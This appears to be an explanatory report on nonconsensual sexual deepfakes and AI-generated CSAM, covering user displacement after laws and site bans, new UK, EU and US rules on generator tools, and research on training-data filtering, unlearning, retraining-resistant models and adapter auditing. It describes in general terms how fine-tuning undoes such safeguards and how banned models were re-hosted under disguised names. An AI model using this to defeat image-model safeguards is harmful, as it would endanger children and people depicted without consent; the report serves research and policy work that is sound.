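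The timing also raises doubts. On Website A, posts began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law, which Congress was debating, or that British regulation contributed, because websites had to complete a risk assessment under Britain's Online Safety Act by 16 March. When they moved the assumed start of the effect back to that date, the average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but it stood out much more clearly from the earlier pattern. This fits a change in March better than one in late April. Users could hardly have foreseen that MrDeepFakes would lose a supplier, so that event is unlikely to explain a change in March.

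On Website B, by contrast, AI-generated posts fell slightly until mid-June and then rose sharply for a month. The researchers think users reacted at different speeds, but the sites may have grown for unrelated reasons.

An outage also complicates the 4chan result. The whole site was down from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted three days after it came back. The request board was below its estimate before the outage and rose above it soon afterwards. Perhaps people had saved up requests, or perhaps those who wanted fakes returned faster than other users. The ranking test can't rule out either explanation, because with ten sections even the most extreme result possible has a p-value of 0.10, twice the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applies a lenient standard by marking the result as significant because no lower value was possible.

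The TAKE IT DOWN Act may have affected the comparison sections too, because it covers genuine intimate pictures as well as fakes. If it discouraged people from posting stolen photographs there, the estimate for the fakes section would be too low and the gap too large.

Finally, the study measures posting rather than generation. Someone could have uploaded a collection saved from MrDeepFakes to Website A without making anything new. That still harms the people depicted, but it doesn't show whether the uploader had access to an image generator. The 4chan requests are closer to a measure of demand for new images, although they don't show whether anyone fulfilled them.

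#### A threat without enforcement

The data end in September 2025, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process the Act requires. So the study tests how people responded to the threat of a law rather than to its enforcement. The study found no sign of removals on any of the three sites.

Website A apparently ignored removal requests and used infrastructure linked to Belize. Website B kept a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it had agreed not to host. Relative to its size, Website A's fakes section grew about four times as much as Website B's AI section. This is consistent with users preferring the site with less legal exposure, but a comparison of two sites can't establish that they did.

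An older case shows the same kind of movement more clearly. In 2018, two large websites for sex advertisements closed within weeks of Congress passing two bills against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, who found that advertisements and visits to offshore sites increased significantly within months. Smith's work on piracy, by contrast, found that blocking many sites at once reduced piracy. The number of remaining alternatives may explain the difference, since nobody blocked the offshore advertising sites.

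### Civitai's ban and the copies

In 2025, payment companies had a larger visible effect on the supply of tools than any law did. Under pressure from them, Civitai announced in May that it would ban models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that the site then deleted at least 50,000 such models. That is more than the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted at the end of 2024, probably because the site had kept growing and some models of real people lacked that tag.

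The ban didn't solve Civitai's problem with payment companies, and card payments on the site paused on 23 May. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Civitai as an example of a platform that turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing their models. Users had already begun organising to save copies, and Civitai's announcement sped up that effort. By July they had moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, under names that disguised the models' purpose.

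About nine in ten of the 50,000 deleted models weren't among the 5,000 that 404 Media found, though some may have been on other sites. But volunteers with limited time would probably save the most popular models first. Before the ban, the top 100 "Celebrity" models, a tiny fraction of the total, accounted for nearly a tenth of downloads. The 5,000 saved models could therefore have represented far more than a tenth of the demand. The deletion may have most helped women depicted by models with few users.

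The copies were also still hosted by a mainstream company that could remove them. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that a few accounts had uploaded much of the sexual material. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of the models but not all. It also left the prolific accounts open, although its policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent. Displacement occurred only because another large host accepted the files. If Hugging Face had banned those few accounts and rejected exact copies of deleted models, the volunteers would have had to find a more obscure host or keep altering the files.

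By early 2026, users of the 4chan request board relied heavily on an archive of such copies, where 63% of the models had been deleted from their original site at least once. Cui and colleagues traced 99.6% of the models shared through it to Hugging Face or Civitai. One of those two companies could therefore have rejected nearly every model at upload. Cui and colleagues recommend that hosts put more effort into stopping harmful models before publication.

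### Laws aimed at the tools

Most laws on sexual fakes punish the person who makes or shares an image. When Transformer looked at Hugging Face in July 2025, neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing the tools used to make these images. Britain and the European Union have since adopted such bans, and some American states have passed narrower laws.

#### Britain

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted to create, or help create, child sexual abuse images. The definition covers programs, files and online services, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies that act abroad, and a company's directors can be personally liable if they consented to it.

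The offence's scope depends largely on the word "adapted". An adapter trained to produce CSAM clearly fits the definition. Stable Diffusion fits it much less well because it has many other uses, even though offenders build on it. The offence therefore applies mainly to people who modify general-purpose models rather than to the developers of those models.

Because the offence includes possession, it covers someone who runs a model at home, where providers' safeguards have no effect, and never shares the results. Police would still need a reason to search the computer. But if they found a custom model there, they could prosecute without finding any images or proving that the model had made them.

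A company that stores users' files commits no offence if it didn't know a file was a CSA image-generator and promptly removes it once it finds out. This gives a model-sharing site a strong reason to act on reports but little reason to look for disguised models itself. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* adds that ministers can permit approved organisations to possess such generators for testing.

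The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but the official text still marked this offence as not in force in late August.

Britain has also created a separate offence for nudify tools. In February, two ministers presented it as a ban on such tools, partly in response to an amendment by Baroness Bertin (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The offence covers people who make, adapt, supply or offer the tools, according to the government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The summary also describes a duty on platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

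It's less clear when the nudify offence took effect. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) discusses intimate image generators among the changes that began on 29 June, but also lists intimate image abuse among the areas where changes were still to come. The Home Office's police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), is dated 15 October, so the government was preparing the police to use it by then.

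People who used nudify tools were already committing an offence by then. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* made it illegal from 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The ban on asking matters for request boards, where most participants never use a generator.

#### The European Union

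The EU's approach affects commercial generators more directly because it makes safeguards a condition of sale. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. The ban was part of a wider package of amendments that came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

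The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the provisional deal that negotiators reached in May. The deal would bar companies from putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or marketing a general-purpose system without reasonable measures to prevent that use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement of the final text refers to "adequate technical safeguards" and states that the ban also covers those who deploy a system for this purpose. The AI Act generally doesn't count personal, non-professional use as deployment, so the ban on deployment probably won't apply to a teenager using an app.

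The rule on safeguards addresses one part of the futility argument, because a company that spends money on filters no longer has to compete in Europe with rivals that lawfully operate without them. The rule would also have applied to Grok as it worked in early January, when people could use it to make nudified images without finding a specialised tool.

It is harder to say how the rule applies to open-weight models. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. A company that runs its own generator can do both, but neither constrains someone who runs a downloaded model. The rule will change little for open models if regulators accept removable filters as adequate. Otherwise, developers will need protections that are built into the weights and survive further training, which is a much harder technical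 problem.

The AI Act regulates companies and products, while national criminal law covers individual offenders. In February 2024 the Commission proposed revising the EU's directive on child sexual abuse to make those national laws more consistent and to cover AI-generated material explicitly. In June 2025 the Parliament voted for a version that would also criminalise AI systems designed mainly for such abuse. A directive binds governments, so it affects offenders only after each country has changed its own law.

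#### The United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with publication and removal, so it doesn't stop anyone from offering a nudify service or a modified model. State laws go further. Minnesota's law targets nudify tools themselves. Arkansas's Act 827, from April 2025, expects developers to have "reasonable safeguards." That test resembles the EU's, but a court would apply it after the harm had occurred.

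A state can't easily keep out a website run from another country, and an open-weight model has no single seller to sue once thousands of people hold copies. These laws are likely to work best against companies with something to lose in the state, including the big commercial providers and the app stores.

### Little enforcement to measure yet

These laws are too recent for anyone to know whether they have reduced the supply of tools. The EU ban had applied for three days by 5 December 2026.

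Britain at least has a baseline. ISD could still reach 163 of 181 nudify websites from there in April 2026, the month the Crime and Policing Act became law. Some of the other 18 may have withdrawn from the country because of earlier rules, or they may have been offline. If ISD repeated the test in 2027 and found that 60 sites had blocked British visitors, that would be good evidence that the law had changed operators' behaviour. It would be weaker evidence about users, who could hide their location or choose one of the hundred or so remaining sites. Visits from Britain would also have to fall to show that people were using the sites less.

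IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, the difficulty of getting data from platforms, and international borders hinder British investigations, including those involving Grok. Cases involving Grok's public replies should have been among the easier ones, since both the request and the result appeared under the user's account. Investigators will usually have less evidence when somebody used an anonymous website abroad.

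So far, payment companies have had the clearest effect on tools, getting Civitai to delete tens of thousands of models within months. They could act quickly because they didn't need to prove a crime or establish jurisdiction. That is also a reason for caution, because they can cut off lawful adult material just as quickly, with no court to check the decision.

### Does a closed site resemble a refusal?

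People adapted when they lost a site or a model, but this does not necessarily count against commercial safeguards. A refusal by a generator differs from a closure in several ways that affect how easily people can adapt.

People who post on a specialised forum or help archive thousands of models are unusually determined, so their behaviour is almost useless for predicting what someone who types one request into a chatbot on a whim would do.

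Closing a forum also leaves people with their images and tools. Members of MrDeepFakes still had their videos and software after it shut, and needed only a new place to post. Civitai's users still had the models they had downloaded. When a commercial generator refuses a request, the user has neither an image to post elsewhere nor a copy of the model. To continue, that person must find another generator, which takes more effort than finding another forum, though not much more if a single search turns up a free nudify service.

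Civitai also announced its ban in advance, which gave people time to make copies. A commercial provider can tighten a filter overnight, and its users have nothing to save beforehand. The Civitai case is therefore a much better guide to open-weight releases than to commercial services, because a developer that withdraws a published model can't delete the copies other people have made.

Researchers could also use synthetic control to measure the effect of refusals directly. If a provider introduced a new safeguard in one country before others, researchers could compare visits to nudify services from that country with visits from a weighted mix of countries where nothing had changed. A jump relative to that mix would indicate displacement, and dividing it by the number of refused users would give a rough switching rate. The EU ban allows a similar comparison because it changed the rules in 27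 countries on the same day. That comparison would need weekly traffic data from before December 2026, and people who hide their location would still be counted in the wrong country.

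## Experiments on making open models harder to misuse

A developer can't recall a published model, so any lasting protection has to be built into the weights before release. The obvious place to start is the training data. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known CSAM images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images that Stability AI had used to train Stable Diffusion.

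The researchers found the images by hash matching rather than by looking at them, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. Because hash matching finds only known images, the true number was probably higher. The images came from many places, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

The researchers sent the images' web addresses to the Canadian centre and its American counterpart, NCMEC, for removal. But an open dataset like this one is hard to clean or to stop people distributing, because its pictures aren't held in one central place. The cleaned version came out eight months later.

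Removing these images was right for the sake of the children in them, but it probably had little effect on what models can generate. Even 1,000 such images in a dataset of five billion would be one in five million, and a model may learn to produce CSAM from lawful pictures alone. More ambitious defences therefore target the ability itself. A developer can leave whole categories of lawful pictures out of the training data, train a finished model to lose an ability, or try to make the ability hard to train back in.

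### Stable Diffusion with and without a filter

The best real-world evidence on filtering comes from Kamachee and colleagues' comparison of Stable Diffusion versions. They report both the number of sexual variants on Civitai and the ratio of sexual variants to other variants. The filter looks much less effective when the ratio is considered than it does from the counts alone.

| Version | Filtering of sexual images | Sexual variants | Ratio of sexual to other variants | Other variants (calculated) |
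|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Little | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 |
| 2.x | Strict | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| XL | Apparently loosened | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 |

Sexual variants fell by 99.5% between versions 1 and 2, but most of that drop reflects how unpopular version 2 was with people who modify models, since other variants also fell by nearly 99%. If version 2 had attracted the same mix as version 1, its 930 other variants would have come with about 456 sexual ones. It had 186, or 59% fewer, which is still a substantial difference.

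The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. Reddit users complained that version 2 was bad at celebrities and artists' styles as well as sexual content, and one said people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual images. But Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and the community's preferences may also have contributed.

Many people evidently stayed with version 1, which was the simplest form of displacement because they didn't have to find a new tool. When XL came out in July 2023, they could get a better model as well, and its ratio of sexual to other variants was higher than version 1's.

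### Filtering out pictures of children

An experiment can separate the filter's effect from other changes between versions. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on two public datasets, with and without a filter, and kept the rest of the training the same.

They filtered out pictures of children rather than sexual pictures. CSAM combines the two, so a model that has never seen one of them should struggle to produce it, and "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, recommend removing children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations. Nobody had tested whether it works. (It would do nothing to protect adults from NCII.)

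#### Finding the pictures

The researchers tried more than 20 automated ways of finding children in two datasets of captioned pictures. On one dataset, the best method found 94% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without. On the other, the best method found 92% and wrongly flagged 13%.

Training sets are so large that a detector missing 6% of the pictures showing children would still leave many in. If 7% of two billion pictures showed children, more than eight million would remain. Checking by hand would be more accurate but extremely expensive at that scale.

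#### What the filtered models could still draw

The researchers couldn't lawfully test for CSAM, so they used images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. These images also require a model to combine the concept of a child with something that changes the child's appearance. Human raters judged whether each attempt succeeded.

The researchers measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. The filtered models needed 12 attempts on one dataset and 9 on the other, or 9 and 7 when software searched for better prompts. At 12 attempts, each attempt had a little over a one-in-five chance of success, even though the filter had removed most pictures of children.

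Filtering had a clearer effect on age. Raters put the average age of the children in successful images at about seven and a half without the filter and about 15 with it. The filter made younger children harder to depict, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

Fine-tuning undid most of the effect of filtering. The filtered models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to about three years. When the researchers fine-tuned models to depict a particular child, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. This matters because many offenders want images of a child they know.

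To test whether a perfect filter would hold up better, the researchers used a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion's training. The original model couldn't draw it. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to open-weight models. The finding for company-hosted models is more encouraging than it sounds, because they tested the filter without the request checks and account bans a commercial provider can add.

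The experiment's main weakness is that it used glasses as a stand-in for sexual content, which is more complex, so the real task may be harder. But the researchers used much smaller models than commercial ones, and they expect a model trained on more data to be easier to misuse, because filtering would miss more pictures of children.

Filtering also had side effects. One filtered model became worse at drawing playgrounds, and both drew mothers as older. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but created others.

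### Removing an ability afterwards

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove an ability from a finished model. In this process, usually called unlearning or concept erasure, the developer adjusts the weights until requests for the unwanted content no longer produce it, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.

Removal methods may only suppress a model's ability to produce unwanted content without erasing it. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) tested three such methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 before and after further fine-tuning, scoring the model's ability to produce the unwanted content (lower is better). For unsafe content, one method scored 0.155, which rose to 0.780 after fine-tuning. Another scored 0.652 even before fine-tuning, so it gave little protection to begin with. The third damaged the model so badly that it couldn't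 make any images.

Removal did badly in the category closest to CSAM and NCII, but it held up better in others. One method kept the score for celebrities below 0.01 after fine-tuning, and two kept the score for copyrighted content at zero.

Kamachee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature. They describe most current methods as brittle because hostile prompts or a little fine-tuning can partly get around them. They still consider removal a worthwhile barrier, which seems right for people who use a downloaded model unmodified. It is less useful against people who download an adapter, because someone else has already done the fine-tuning for them.

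Removal makes more sense on a company's own servers, where the company controls the model and can add other checks. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that Civitai uses a form of removal to prevent CSAM in its online generator. This does not affect the models that people download from the site.

### Making a model resist retraining

Because fine-tuning defeats both filtering and removal, some researchers have tried to make fine-tuning fail. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an early approach. If someone tries to teach the model a removed concept, the model also starts to lose related harmless abilities, which slows the relearning.

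*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training. One trains the model on safe pictures so that it keeps its ordinary abilities. The other trains it to do badly on the unwanted pictures and pushes its internal responses to them towards random noise.

The noise targets the model's inner layers because a model can draw something badly while those layers still hold most of the information needed to draw it well. Fine-tuning can then quickly restore the ability. According to information theory, the output can't contain more information about the original concept than the layers that produced it, so removing the information from those layers also limits the output.

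Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on an older version of Stable Diffusion, using 26 objects, ten artistic styles and a small set of pornographic images. They compared it with a standard removal method and an earlier attempt to block retraining. Under attack, the model protected by the standard method could soon make explicit images again. The earlier blocking method prevented this but made the model bad at learning anything. The model protected by GIFT mostly produced noise or failed images when asked for sexual content, and could still learn harmless subjects.

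The resistance was only partial in the tests on artistic styles. During a long enough attack, the protected model began to produce pictures much like those the attacker had supplied, but it didn't learn to apply the style to a new subject. This is of little use to an attacker, who already has those pictures.

GIFT is the most promising result of its kind here, but it is far from ready to protect a real release. It removes one concept at a time, may damage harmless abilities that resemble the harmful one, and could fail against better attacks. It also needs representative examples of the unwanted images. For CSAM, a developer generally can't lawfully keep such a collection, so it would have to train on lawful substitutes and hope the protection carried over.

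Creţu and colleagues suggest that successfully modifying an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch. The GIFT experiments did not come close to testing that standard. It has to be high because one skilled person can supply a modified model to many others. A defence that stops 99% of people who try to modify a model may therefore achieve very little unless model-sharing sites also catch what the remaining 1% upload.

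### Testing when the output is a crime

Developers normally test a safeguard by trying to make the model fail. American law forbids this for CSAM, so companies there can't directly check whether their filter or removal method worked. The UK government, explaining an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, wrote that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail".

Permission to generate the images would solve only part of the problem. Testers cannot try every prompt and every kind of fine-tuning, so a clean result covers only the attacks they tried. Creţu and colleagues also point out that raters disagreed about whether some images showed a child wearing glasses, and sexual conduct is harder to define. They argue that a defence should aim to make a model useless to offenders, which requires knowing what offenders would accept.

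Britain has nevertheless decided to allow some direct testing. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced powers for ministers to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, these testers could assess models before release, though some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extended the plan to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

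The power to authorise testing is now part of the Crime and Policing Act, but ministers have to make regulations before testers can rely on it. It could be most useful for letting approved organisations hold models that offenders have modified, because researchers need these models to develop ways of detecting them. The power doesn't oblige any developer to test, and a British authorisation wouldn't protect anyone from prosecution in the United States, where many of the largest developers are based.

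### Auditing a model without making an image

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Boston University and Thorn have found a way to examine an adapter while avoiding the legal problem. Vinith Suriyakumar, who led the work, told Zewe in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that the team had to "throw out the entire toolkit" because the law ruled out the usual tests.

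The researchers attach the adapter to its base model and feed in random noise, the usual starting point for a picture, without a prompt. They record how the model's inner layers respond at several steps, but never convert the result into an image. They repeat this with different noise and average the recordings to get a numerical profile of how the adapter changes the model's behaviour. They then use a classifier trained on the profiles of known adapters to check whether the new adapter resembles those made for CSAM.

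Examining the adapter's weights directly would be simpler, but it can mislead. In a test with adult adapters from Civitai, a weights-based classifier had partly learned to recognise how the adapters were trained rather than what they did. After the researchers made a superficial change that left the adapters' function intact, the chance that this classifier would rank a random sexual adapter above a random ordinary one fell from 92% to 83%. With the noise method, that chance rose from 92% to 94%.

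For the main test, the researchers got access through authorised organisations to adapters made for CSAM, and never handled the abuse images themselves. The method identified every one of these adapters, which Zewe reports as 100% accuracy, but the samples were small.

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
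| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1 | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the adapters are a random sample of those in circulation, which they may not be. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results more cautiously than the publicity does, and say the results don't establish near-perfect detection in practice.

False alarms could be a bigger problem for a model-sharing site. The method wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and about 4% for FLUX.1. Suppose a site receives 100,000 adapters, 100 of which are made for CSAM. Even if the method catches all 100, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 mistaken flags, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct. At a 4% rate, about one flag in 40 would be correct.

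Someone then has to check the flagged adapters, and in the United States they can't legally do so by generating images. A site could look at the adapter's description and the uploader's other files, or refuse anything the method flags. Refusal would be a fairly small burden at a 1% error rate, since most honest uploaders would never notice the system. The method also flagged a few per cent of adapters for adult sexual content, and the researchers think some of those may have been trained on CSAM.

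The method can't yet assess base models, and it looks only for adapters trained directly on prohibited material. The team hasn't tested it against many kinds of deliberate disguise, and asks anyone who finds a weakness to report it privately. Still, the method would let a site check every upload before publication, whereas Civitai now relies on users and outsiders to report harmful models.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a way to identify an adapter's training subject from its weights, without running the model. The method takes little computing power, so it could be practical for a large site if people can't disguise their adapters to evade it. Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, propose combining several kinds of evidence but haven't yet tested the combination in controlled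 experiments.

### What developers disclose

These defences help only if developers use them, and the makers of popular open-weight video models reveal very little about whether they do. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences for ten model families and wrote to the developers. They received one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX.

| Safeguard | Models for which the developer mentioned it |
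|---|---|
| Filtering sexual images from the training data | 2 of 10, one of them only by email |
| Removing abilities or resisting retraining | 0 of 10 |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 of 10, one of them only by email |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Prohibiting NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 |

The email said the company had filtered its data and tested the model, but not how. Only Nvidia's Cosmos came with a substantial account of testing for sexual content. The most common safeguard was a licence term, which costs the developer almost nothing and is practically unenforceable.

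Some developers may have done more than they reported, and the researchers read only English-language documents. But Black Forest Labs published detailed results for its FLUX.2 image models, so a company can evidently describe its safeguards and still release a competitive model. If the video developers did the same, researchers could compare the ratio of sexual to other variants across ten models with different safeguards. That would test filtering much better than comparing three versions of Stable Diffusion.
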